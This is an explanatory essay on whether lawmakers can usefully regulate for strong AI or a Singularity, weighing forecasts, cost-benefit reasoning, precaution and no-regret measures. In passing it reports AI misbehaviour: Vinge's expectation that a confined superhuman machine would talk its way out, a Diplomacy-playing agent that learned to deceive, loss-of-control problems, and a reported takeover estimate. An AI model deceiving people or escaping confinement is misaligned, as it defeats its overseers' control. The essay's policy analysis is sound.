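# Can legislators usefully regulate for a Singularity or strong AI?

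## What strong AI and the Singularity are, and why their effects are hard to predict

Strong AI is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Most researchers and companies now call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). Artificial superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human abilities in most fields. The Singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer foresee what follows. Members of the United States Congress have introduced bills aimed at such systems, though people still dispute whether any current system counts as AGI. Some critics argue that strong AI could arrive in too many ways for anyone to write useful laws against each. Others reply that even a small chance of very large harm justifies preparing.

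Researchers share no agreed threshold for either AGI or superintelligence, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, a news report of October 2026. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he proposes to test for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a different test, in which a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could pass either test and fail the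 other, so if a statute said only "AGI", a court would have to choose between definitions.

"Strong AI" also has an older meaning in philosophy. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used the phrase for the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and understands things. He argued against it by imagining himself in a locked room, following English rules for matching Chinese symbols to one another. People outside would take his written answers for those of a native speaker, but he would understand no Chinese. On Searle's view, a machine could do all the work of an engineer or a lawyer without understanding anything. It would still be strong AI in the sense that concerns legislators, because the harm it might do depends on what it can do.

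### The argument from self-improving machines

The statistician I. J. Good gave the first clear statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good welcomed the prospect and thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. His condition was that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He declined to speculate about later generations of machines, writing "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

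Good's argument doesn't determine how fast machines would improve, because its premises are consistent with accelerating, steady or slowing progress. Suppose the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The intervals are then 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which sum to four years, so any number of redesigns could happen within that time. If every redesign takes two years, progress is steady. If each takes longer than the last because the easy improvements were made first, progress slows.

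*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the idea its popular name. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, traced the word to a remark by John von Neumann, but tied it to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He listed four routes to such intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. A 1993 law against thinking computers would have covered only one of these. Vinge also doubted that a ban could work, arguing that each advance brings such a large advantage that banning it only ensures that somebody else gets there first.

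Later writers disagree on how abrupt the break would be. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) found that careful accounts share three elements (acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence) but give durations ranging from a few hours to several decades. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) doubts that the break will be complete. He reviews the printing press, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet, and finds that institutions eventually absorbed each of them. This record is only partly reassuring, because none of those inventions could do research on its own successor, and Good's argument depends on that one ability. Makrehchi expects AI's typical effects to be governable but allows for extreme ones.

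### When strong AI might arrive

Forecasts of the date differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It asked when more than half of its panel would agree that AGI, as defined above, exists.

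The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, looks at milestones inside AI companies. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast when the "automated coder" would arrive, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for software work. The group revised those forecasts in August. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) covered the "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied a week later in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Hassabis gave his own dates in an October interview, reported by Tom's Guide in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

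| Forecaster, 2026 | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May | Panel majority agrees AGI exists | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May | Same | Median 2047 | Same |
| AI Futures Project, April | Automated coder | Medians mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) | Not clearly stated |
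| AI Futures Project, August | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 (Brendan Halstead) | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| Tom's Guide, on Hassabis, October | Human-level AI | 2028 or 2029 | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% during 2027 | None stated |

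The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. They gave that an 80% chance, so their unconditional chance of AGI is roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. The August and November forecasts of the AI Futures Project leave out any deliberate slowdown, including one that governments impose. They describe what legislators would face if they did nothing, which makes them the right baseline for judging a law but a poor guide to what will happen.

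The forecasts are also changing quickly. In August the AI Futures Project judged that real progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Three months later Lifland and colleagues drew on an estimate by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic's current progress is about twice its historical rate. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. This is weak evidence for so large a revision, because it covers only one company, the range is wide, and the forecasters warned that they had published in haste and might have made modelling errors. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting, though he also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within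 six to twelve months. By 19 November the defence press was also covering the subject. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts as saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as early as next year.

Past accuracy gives some reason to discount the slowest forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found superforecasters much too slow, experts somewhat too slow, and company leaders slightly too fast. For example, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. But success on software tasks is still some way from outperforming professionals in every office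 occupation, and enthusiasts have been wrong too. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast could still prove right.

Asking more experts does not resolve the uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed roughly half of the variation in their panel's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. Policy analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations like this, in which experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities.

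Official bodies have responded by giving a range of possible outcomes. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and 91 co-authors (2026), reviewed the evidence with advice from nominees of 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2026) summarises that report's outlook to 2030, in which AI progress might slow, level off or continue. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) describes four plausible classes of trajectory, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The two ranges are not independent, because the OECD says its paper contributed to the international report.

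### How fast, in whose hands, and with what effects

Even a legislator who knew when strong AI would arrive would not know how much time there would be to react. Forecasters call the climb from the first strong systems to far stronger ones "takeoff". In the AI Futures Project's August update, Halstead estimated how long it would take to get from an automated coder to an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He adjusted the group's computer model by hand. In a quarter of the simulated futures, he imposed a minimum of six months to allow for bottlenecks the model might have missed. He also drew a maximum at random from two, five or ten years and no limit, because the model ignores AI's effect on chip production. These adjustments are informed guesses, and they allow for anything from a takeoff that ends before a bill leaves committee to one that lasts through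 several elections.

It may be even harder to foresee who will control the technology. Makrehchi describes two opposite tendencies. Training the largest systems takes so much capital that production is concentrated in a few firms, yet a trained model costs little to copy once its developer releases the weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A law that regulates five companies suits concentrated production but does little once the weights are public. Vinge feared that nobody would be in control. He compared confining a superhuman machine to locking up a person whose jailers think a million times more slowly, and expected the machine to talk its way out.

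*AI 2027* predicted technology better than politics, and a statute has to work in both. When its authors graded the scenario in August, they found the section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, very accurate. The section on mid-2026 had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and making computing power a high priority, but as far as they could tell, that had not happened. Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI.

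The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies. On average, they gave a 35% probability to the level of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture and 11% to that of the rise of humans, leaving about 30% for the level of credit cards or lower. These outcomes call for very different laws. If AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, Makrehchi expects it to take over tasks within jobs and displace workers before the wider benefits arrive. Retraining and wage insurance would be sensible responses in that case. He also considers a rupture in which wealth concentrates at unprecedented rates and destabilises political institutions, and wage insurance would do little to address that. There are also security risks, because a model that helps to design medicines may also help to design a pathogen.

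### What a statute can do, and when it is useful

A legislature has a limited set of tools. It can forbid an activity, or require something of those who carry it out, such as a test, a report or a licence. It can spend money, for instance on research or emergency planning, and decide who is liable to pay when harm occurs. It can also let an agency write detailed rules later, when more is known. Many proposals combine these tools. An essay in The Regulatory Review suggests standards modelled on the advance review of clinical trials, with a public agency to check compliance, and observes that a product recall might come too late for a machine of human-level intelligence.

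Most such duties need a trigger, an observable event or test result that puts them into effect. One common trigger is a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model above which the law applies. Developers can count these operations. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁷ seconds, about 116 days, perform 10²⁶ operations in total. A law with a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover that model, and the developer would know this before training began. A compute threshold lets lawmakers avoid defining intelligence, but it measures what goes into a model instead of what the model can do. The AI Futures Project remarks that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability is becoming harder to defend.

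A law is useful, in the sense that matters here, if it lowers expected harm by more than it costs. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If p₀ and H₀ are the probability and size of the harm without the law, p₁ and H₁ the same quantities with it, and C the law's cost, the law is useful when

p₀H₀ − p₁H₁ > C.

The drawbacks of a law include the burden of compliance and enforcement, the benefits it delays or prevents, and any new danger it creates. Hassabis had such drawbacks in mind when he told an interviewer that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", as The Free Press Journal reports.

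The test does not always require a precise forecast. If a law costs $1 billion and cuts the probability of a $1 trillion harm by a fifth, it breaks even when that probability is 0.5%, so people who put the probability at 2% and at 40% should both vote for it. It is harder to estimate how much the law would reduce the probability, because that depends on how strong AI arrives and whether the law can reach the people who build it.

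## The case against legislating for each scenario, and the case for preparing anyway

A person can accept that strong AI may be dangerous and still think legislators should leave it alone for now, because the danger could take so many forms. Written out in steps, this impracticality argument runs:

1. Strong AI could arrive, and affect society, in a great many ways. Each specified way is one scenario.
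2. Each scenario is improbable.
3. Each scenario needs a different law.
4. Each law is costly.
5. Therefore a law against any one scenario will usually cost more than the expected harm it prevents, and legislators cannot usefully write one for each.

The conclusion applies only to laws aimed at a single scenario. It doesn't follow that legislators should do nothing, because one law might help in many scenarios. Premise 3 rules out such a law, but critics of early legislation have mostly defended the other premises.

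The AI practitioner Rachel Lomasky defended the first premise in *AI May Teach Us Many Lessons… When It Arrives* (Cato Unbound, 2018). She called planning for "real" AI a "fool's errand". She argued that nobody knew which line of research would produce it, and that even someone who knew what the machines would be like could not predict their effects on society. Her example was ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. In 1966 a medical journal predicted that a computer system for this purpose could handle several hundred patients an hour, but fifty years later Lomasky found only apps that were "little more than toys". She also doubted that legislators could understand the subject, since they had just questioned Mark Zuckerberg without grasping the basics of Facebook's business.

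She argued partly that the issue was not urgent, because general intelligence was so far off that it was hard to tell what form it would take. That argument looks much weaker now that Hassabis expects human-level AI in 2028 or 2029. Her point about effects has held up better, as the political misjudgements in *AI 2027* suggest.

Matthew Scherer's article *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* gives reasons to expect any AI law to fail to achieve its aim. In a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher divides those reasons into eight problems. He answers some of them and reports Scherer's answer to another.

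| Problem | Difficulty for a law | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A definition based on human likeness misses chess computers, and one based on goal-directed action takes in a stamping machine | Legislators already regulate "energy" and "medicine", which are vague too |
| Foreseeability | Makers usually answer for harm they could reasonably foresee, and AI can surprise its makers | Strict liability requires no fault |
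| Local control | The people legally responsible for a system lose control of it | None |
| Global control | No human can control the system | None |
| Discreetness | Small teams could build AI online, out of regulators' sight | Large, visible companies will probably do most of the work |
| Diffuseness | Team members may work in several jurisdictions | Global coordination, which has a poor record |
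| Discreteness | Developers combine ready-made components, and nobody appreciates the joint effect until later | None |
| Opacity | Outsiders cannot tell how a system works | None |

Scherer proposes a form of regulation despite these problems. The two control problems are a reason not to wait, because if nobody can control a system, a law that takes effect after the damage comes too late. The other problems make a law harder to write and enforce, which supports premise 4 but doesn't show that the drawbacks always outweigh the benefits.

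### The hidden costs of a law

Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that most estimates of a law's cost count compliance and enforcement but omit the larger part, the cost of learning enough to write good rules. He builds on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that nobody can gather in one place the knowledge a planner needs. To write good rules for self-driving cars, legislators would have to understand the sensors and software, how much risk people in each town will accept, what they would give up for convenience, and how local roads and weather affect the cars. People often don't know their own preferences until they have to choose. Dickinson points out that scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, after at least a century of interest, and asks what hope there is of writing wise laws about generative AI.

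Legislators who lack this knowledge tend to get it from the industry, which leads to a second problem. Large companies recommend rules that match what they already do and that smaller rivals struggle to meet. Economists call this regulatory capture. A third problem is delay. American agencies must complete so many analyses and prepare for so many lawsuits before issuing a rule that the technology may have changed by the time the rule takes effect, and the agencies then hesitate to reopen it.

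Dickinson's best example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in the 1980s to stop hacking. It penalises anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. Once every office had computers, a prosecutor could plausibly apply those words to an employee who broke company policy by checking private email at work. Federal courts disagreed about this for decades. In 2021 the Supreme Court adopted a narrow reading, by six votes to three, in the case of a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for personal reasons. A law aimed at one narrow problem had exposed ordinary office workers to prosecution for a generation, and nobody considered that risk when Congress voted.

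Dickinson would rather have courts apply general law, such as negligence, contract and fraud, case by case. Innovation would be legal until it demonstrably caused harm. His main examples are chatbots that defame people, accidents involving automated systems, deep fakes and deceptive web design. In each, a victim survives to sue and a court can order a remedy. That would not be true of the largest harms strong AI might cause, so his examples are little evidence of how general law would handle them. His preference for general rules also conflicts with premise 3, because if broad legal principles can cope with inventions nobody foresaw, a legislator doesn't need a separate law for each scenario.

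### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for harm also has a drawback, which David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described as a dilemma. The legal scholar Noam Kolt quotes him in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, people have built so much of their lives around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

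Suppose five companies sell a new kind of AI model this year. One short statute could change what the companies do, but the legislature has no evidence about what to require. Ten years later it has plenty of evidence, but hospitals and banks cannot go a week without the models. Supporters of the impracticality argument emphasise the early lack of evidence, while supporters of preparation emphasise the later dependence. With strong AI, changing the technology later could be even harder than Collingridge described, because a system outside human control might be impossible to change.

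Kolt responds by proposing that governments gather information while change is still easy. They could measure the capabilities of the leading systems themselves or hire contractors to do it. They could also require developers to audit their systems and disclose the results, or protect and pay employees who report dangers. According to openparliament.ca, Yoshua Bengio gave similar advice to a Canadian parliamentary committee. He said that "nobody has a crystal ball," so governments should invest in seeing further ahead and make sure they avoid the catastrophic cases.

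Better information eases the dilemma but can't remove it. Kolt himself describes AI systems that developed abilities without warning, including an agent trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy that learned to deceive its opponents. Tests of this year's systems may therefore reveal little about next year's. Whether legislators should wait for more information is a separate question, which depends on how quickly the information arrives and what happens in the meantime.

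### The preparation argument

The case for acting before anyone knows which scenario will occur also has four steps:

1. In some scenarios the loss is so large that even a small probability makes the expected loss large.
2. Some of these losses are irreversible, so nobody can repair them or compensate the victims.
3. Some measures available now would reduce these losses by more than the measures cost, whichever scenario occurs.
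4. Therefore legislators should adopt those measures now.

The phrase "whichever scenario occurs" in step 3 is stronger than necessary, because a measure can fail in some scenarios and still be worthwhile on average.

Richard Posner, a federal judge and a founder of the economic study of law, argued in his book *Catastrophe* (2004), and again in *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008), that policymakers pay too little attention to disasters whose probability is very low or unknown but whose losses would be enormous. His method was to put a price on such disasters and compare it with the cost of preventing them. In a talk covered by Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, he calculated the cost of a bioterrorist plague that kills 100 million Americans. He also worked backwards from what a government spends to the probability its spending implies. If a government spends $10 million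 a year to remove a risk of losing $10 trillion, and refuses to spend more, it is acting as though the annual probability were one in a million. Voters can then question whether that probability is believable.

AI had only a small part in Posner's book. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, explains that Posner worked through four risks (asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism) and critically examines his claim to have a consistent method for all four. But passages collected in MIRI's *Richard Posner on AI Dangers* show that Posner expected robots smarter than humans, perhaps within decades. He listed AI among the technologies whose accidents could be catastrophic, and thought that slowing technology down might be the right response.

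The mathematics behind Step 1, which the economist Martin Weitzman developed in a 2009 article on catastrophic climate change, depends largely on how quickly probability falls as losses grow. If the probability of a loss greater than x is proportional to 1/x², a loss ten times as large is a hundred times rarer. Losses of $10–100 billion then add only a tenth as much to the expected loss as losses of $1–10 billion, so a legislator can safely concentrate on the ordinary cases. If the probability is instead proportional to 1/x, a loss ten times as large is only ten times rarer. Each tenfold range then adds the same amount to the expected loss, which grows without limit as the calculation includes larger losses. Statisticians call this a fat-tailed distribution.

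Weitzman traced fat tails to ignorance. With few past observations, nobody knows how widely outcomes vary, so forecasts must allow for very wide variation. His argument applies well to strong AI, because there are no past arrivals to learn from. But his most striking result, an unlimited expected loss, holds only if the possible loss has no limit. If an analyst caps the loss, the expected loss becomes finite and depends heavily on the cap. Even with a cap, the most typical scenario may be a poor guide to how much preparation is worthwhile.

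### What Sunstein and Kolt recommend

Both sides of the dispute cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Dickinson quotes his warning that fear pushes elected officials towards laws that no rational accounting could justify. James Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, cites his criticism of precaution as a general rule, and Kolt cites him in favour of preparing for catastrophe. Sunstein's positions are consistent because he defends precaution only for a narrow set of cases.

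He defends maximin there, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Suppose policy A brings either a gain of $100 billion or a loss of $10 trillion, and policy B brings a certain loss of $50 billion. A government following maximin chooses B, however unlikely the $10 trillion loss is. If its probability is 0.1%, policy A has an expected gain of about $90 billion, so choosing B gives up about $140 billion on average. According to Kolt, Sunstein considers maximin unsuitable for most public policy for this kind of reason. He reserves it for Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

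Strong AI only partly fits that description. Experts do assign probabilities, but they disagree widely. Maximin also gives no clear answer when both choices could end in catastrophe. Broughel observes that some writers have proposed global surveillance to prevent an AI disaster, and that a global totalitarian regime would itself threaten civilisation.

Kolt offers a fuller programme for regulating AI "black swans", Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. He argues that AI companies won't guard against such events on their own, because they are racing one another and most of the harm would fall on others. He proposes five principles for regulators: anticipate large-scale harm, use a varied portfolio of measures, choose measures that still work as AI spreads, keep experimenting, and give extra weight to worst cases.

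Kolt's portfolio of measures is his most direct answer to the problem of many scenarios. Two safeguards that each fail one time in five will both fail only one time in 25 if their failures are independent, but the second adds nothing if whatever defeats one also defeats the other. Kolt therefore wants measures that act at different points, such as checks on chip makers' customers, incentives for developers to spend more on safety, and limits on how people use finished systems. He would also divide the work among several regulators. He favours a proposal to have private auditing firms compete for AI companies' business. This might reduce the capture that worries Dickinson, but an auditor who depends on a company for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

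Experiments would help sort good measures from bad. In one of Kolt's examples, a government pays members of the public to find flaws in high-risk systems, randomly assigns them different reward levels, and secretly plants flaws to see whether anyone finds them. Such experiments work for harms that occur often enough to measure, but they can't test how well a law prevents a unique catastrophe. Kolt accepts that even a varied portfolio of measures may fail.

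### Fifty scenarios and one budget

An invented example lets us compare the two arguments in dollars. Suppose each of 50 scenarios has a 0.1% chance of happening and would cause a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is $10 billion per scenario, or $500 billion in total. Legislators are considering three measures, each costing $15 billion.

| Measure | Expected loss avoided | Expected loss added | Net saving | Worth $15 billion? |
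|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law that halves the loss in one scenario | $5 billion | None | $5 billion | No |
| A general measure that cuts losses by 10% in 30 scenarios | $30 billion | None | $30 billion | Yes |
| The same general measure, if it also raises losses by 10% in the other 20 | $30 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | No |

The first row shows the impracticality argument, which is correct on these numbers, since fifty such laws would cost $750 billion and save $250 billion. The second row shows the preparation argument, which is also correct. The general measure removes only a tenth of the loss in any one scenario, compared with half for the specific law, but works in 30 scenarios.

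The third row shows how the general measure can fail. It gains $1 billion in each scenario where it helps and loses $1 billion in each where it does harm, so the scenarios it helps must outnumber those it harms by more than 15. If it affects all 50, it must help in at least 33. A legislator who cannot predict which scenario will happen may still be able to judge whether a measure helps in most of them, which is easier but can still be difficult. For example, a pause in AI development might prevent an accident in one country but let a less careful rival in another take the lead, which Broughel thinks could increase the danger overall.

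A law for a single scenario makes sense if that scenario is likely enough. A law that halves a $10 trillion loss and costs $15 billion breaks even when the scenario's probability is 0.3%. If evidence raises the probability of one route to disaster, such as help with making a pathogen, above that level, the impracticality argument no longer applies to it, however many other scenarios there are.

Real scenarios aren't equally likely, and nobody has thought of some of them. Those unforeseen scenarios are a slight reason to prefer general measures, because a law written for a specific scenario can't help with them. A general law might, though it might also make them worse.

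### Precaution as a legal duty

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already requires states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, even though scientists disagree about its probability. The argument combines two principles. The first is the precautionary principle, which began in environmental policy and holds that when an activity could cause serious and irreversible harm, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying preventive measures. The paper argues that this is now a general principle of international law. The second is the right to life, under which states must protect people from threats as well as refrain from killing them.

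Druzin and colleagues see no existing framework that fulfils this duty. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, was the first binding treaty on the subject, but it doesn't specifically address extinction. The first step in their argument is the weakest, because they accept that lawyers still debate the exact legal content of the precautionary principle, and a government that rejects their reading can deny having the duty. Even if they are right, the duty doesn't specify what a state should do. One government might claim to meet it by funding research, and another by banning a class of models.

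A deeper problem with using the principle to guide policy is that preventive measures carry risks too. Broughel gives the example of golden rice, which scientists engineered to treat vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, European rules on modified crops delayed it by as much as ten years and led to many deaths in poor countries. Kolt, who supports regulation, also warns that heavy restrictions on AI could hold back research that makes AI safer, just as some pandemic lockdowns kept people from getting medical care. In the 50-scenario example, a strict follower of the principle would count the 30 scenarios in which the measure helps and ignore the 20 in which it does harm.

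Broughel makes one exception, for harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, where he thinks strict oversight can be sensible. For example, he would restrict access to software likely to give people easy ways to make dangerous pathogens. His remaining disagreement with Druzin and colleagues is therefore largely about how probable such a harm must be to justify a legal response.

For everything else Broughel recommends resilience, by which he means letting markets make society richer and better able to cope with whatever happens. He supports this with a table of eight situations, which vary by whether AGI is feasible, how dangerous it is and how costly prevention would be. Resilience is the better strategy in four, and prevention is clearly better in none. But counting situations this way gives a harmless AGI the same weight as one that could end humanity. The dangerous cases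 could account for far more expected loss than all the others together, and where prevention is feasible in those cases, even his own table doesn't settle which strategy is better.

### Pascal's mugging

Broughel's sharpest objection to preparing is that some advocates of AI regulation argue like the mugger in "Pascal's Mugging", a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The mugger, who has forgotten his weapon, asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until the expected value favours paying. Similarly, when the possible loss is the whole of humanity, these advocates can justify almost any cost by pointing to a remote chance of preventing it.

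He proposes asking for evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. If advocates can supply both, he accepts that there may be good reasons to devote significant resources to the problem. It is reasonable to ask for evidence that a solution would work, but difficult to provide evidence of a problem that has never occurred. Before the first nuclear weapon existed, for example, nobody could have shown empirically that one would work in war.

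The mugging works only if the promised reward can grow without bound, so another way to stop it is to limit the stakes. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, agree that arguments from the vast number of people who might live in future would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which makes those arguments useless to a democratic government. But they argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes.

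If the stakes are finite, a remote enough possibility justifies only a little spending. At $10 million each, a figure close to those that federal agencies use for safety rules, the lives of roughly 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A measure that reduces the chance of everybody's death by one in 10,000 is then worth $340 billion to Americans, while one that reduces it by one in a billion is worth $3.4 million.

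### Is strong AI still a low-probability risk?

The stated probabilities of disaster are also much too high for the mugging comparison to fit. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10% or higher, but their footnote cites a second survey for that figure. A person can also think that something "could" happen without giving it a 10% chance.

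*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked 2,778 researchers for probabilities directly. The median answer for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5% on most versions of the question, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have a good general forecasting record.

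These figures are estimates, not measurements like the accident statistics for driving. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it, and expertise in building AI doesn't make a person good at predicting what societies will do with it. The surveys also predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. Todd found that superforecasters greatly underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve, which is some reason to raise their estimate of the risk, although a person can be wrong about capabilities and right about harm. Even so, the lowest estimate here is about one in 260, and engineers and insurers routinely deal with far smaller probabilities without being accused of falling for Pascal's mugging.

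The same risk can sound large or small depending on the period over which it is stated. Posner cites an official estimate that New Orleans had a 0.33% chance of flooding in any year, which comes to almost 10% over 30 years. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.05% a year, which a politician who looks no further than the next election can easily ignore.

Dividing the risk into more scenarios has a similar effect. In the invented example, 50 scenarios at 0.1% each give nearly a 5% chance that at least one happens. If an analyst splits each into ten more detailed versions, there are 500 scenarios at 0.01% each, and every one looks negligible, though the total risk is the same. Premise 2 of the impracticality argument is therefore true of any scenario described in enough detail, and a legislator can't use it to judge the overall risk. Strong AI itself can no longer fairly be called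 "low-probability", since the Forecasting Research Institute's experts think it has an 80% chance of arriving this century. A catastrophe resulting from strong AI can be called that only in the sense that most experts think it less likely than not.

The effect of a law on the risk can still be a very small probability. Researchers who agree on a 5% risk of disaster may have no idea whether a particular statute would reduce it to 4% or to 4.999999%. At the valuation above, the first reduction would be worth $34 trillion to Americans and the second $34 million. Broughel's request for evidence that a solution will work is hardest to meet here, and a higher estimate of the danger doesn't provide that evidence.

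## Choosing not to legislate: the White House report of 2016 and the accord of 2026

A government that can't tell whether a law would reduce the danger may fund research and watch for warning signs instead of passing one. The United States did this in 2016, when federal officials believed strong AI was decades away. It again chose not to legislate in 2026, but this time the President's main reason was that the technology was too important to slow down.

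In 2016, officials explained their reasoning in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which followed five public workshops and 161 responses to a request for information. The Council agreed with experts in private companies that strong AI, which it called "General AI", was at least decades away. In a covering letter, President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called such machines "very unlikely" within 20 years.

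The Council described the Singularity, including the possibility that people would lose control of their destiny or die out, but judged that worries about superintelligent General AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not those worries were justified. It said the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems AI already caused, and fund research on the longer-term ones.

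People who worried about strong AI disagreed about whether this was good news. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), because the Council had acknowledged the risk and recommended research on it. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected to the report's comparison of AI's promise with that of mobile computing. He thought the origin of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain were closer comparisons, and suspected that officials had chosen the milder one to avoid alarming the public.

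### Measures worth having either way

The Council was recommending what economists call no-regret measures, which are worth their cost whether or not strong AI arrives. Suppose a measure costs C and brings a benefit b in any case. If strong AI arrives, which has probability p, the measure brings a further benefit B. It is worthwhile on average when

b + pB > C,

and it is no-regret when b alone exceeds C, because then nobody needs to know p.

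A measure with b = 5, B = 100 and C = 20 loses 15 if strong AI never comes, so it is not a no-regret measure. A government should reject it at p = 5%, when its average benefit is 10 and so less than C, but adopt it at p = 30%, when its average benefit is 35. The Council's claim that policy should be almost the same either way is therefore reasonable only if p is small over the period in question. The claim depended on the 20-year forecast, for which the evidence was mixed. The Council cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance by 2040, four years after the forecast runs out.

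The legal scholar Edward Rubin, in *Beneficial Precaution*, applies the same approach directly to the Singularity, which he defines as the point at which machines design, build and operate other machines. He asks what policymakers should do when some specialists predict a catastrophe and others dismiss it. His model is climate change, about which specialists disagreed for some three decades. Governments could have spent those decades building renewable energy, mass transit and intelligent buildings, all of which would have been useful even if the sceptics had been right. The harm he fears from the Singularity is economic. Inequality would grow exponentially, much of the workforce would become unemployable, and the disruption would destroy democracy. He proposes three measures that would also bring benefits now:

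- comprehensive job retraining, which would move people who are unemployed today into service work
- more funding for the arts and other self-fulfilling pursuits
- an education that prepares people for leisure as well as for work.

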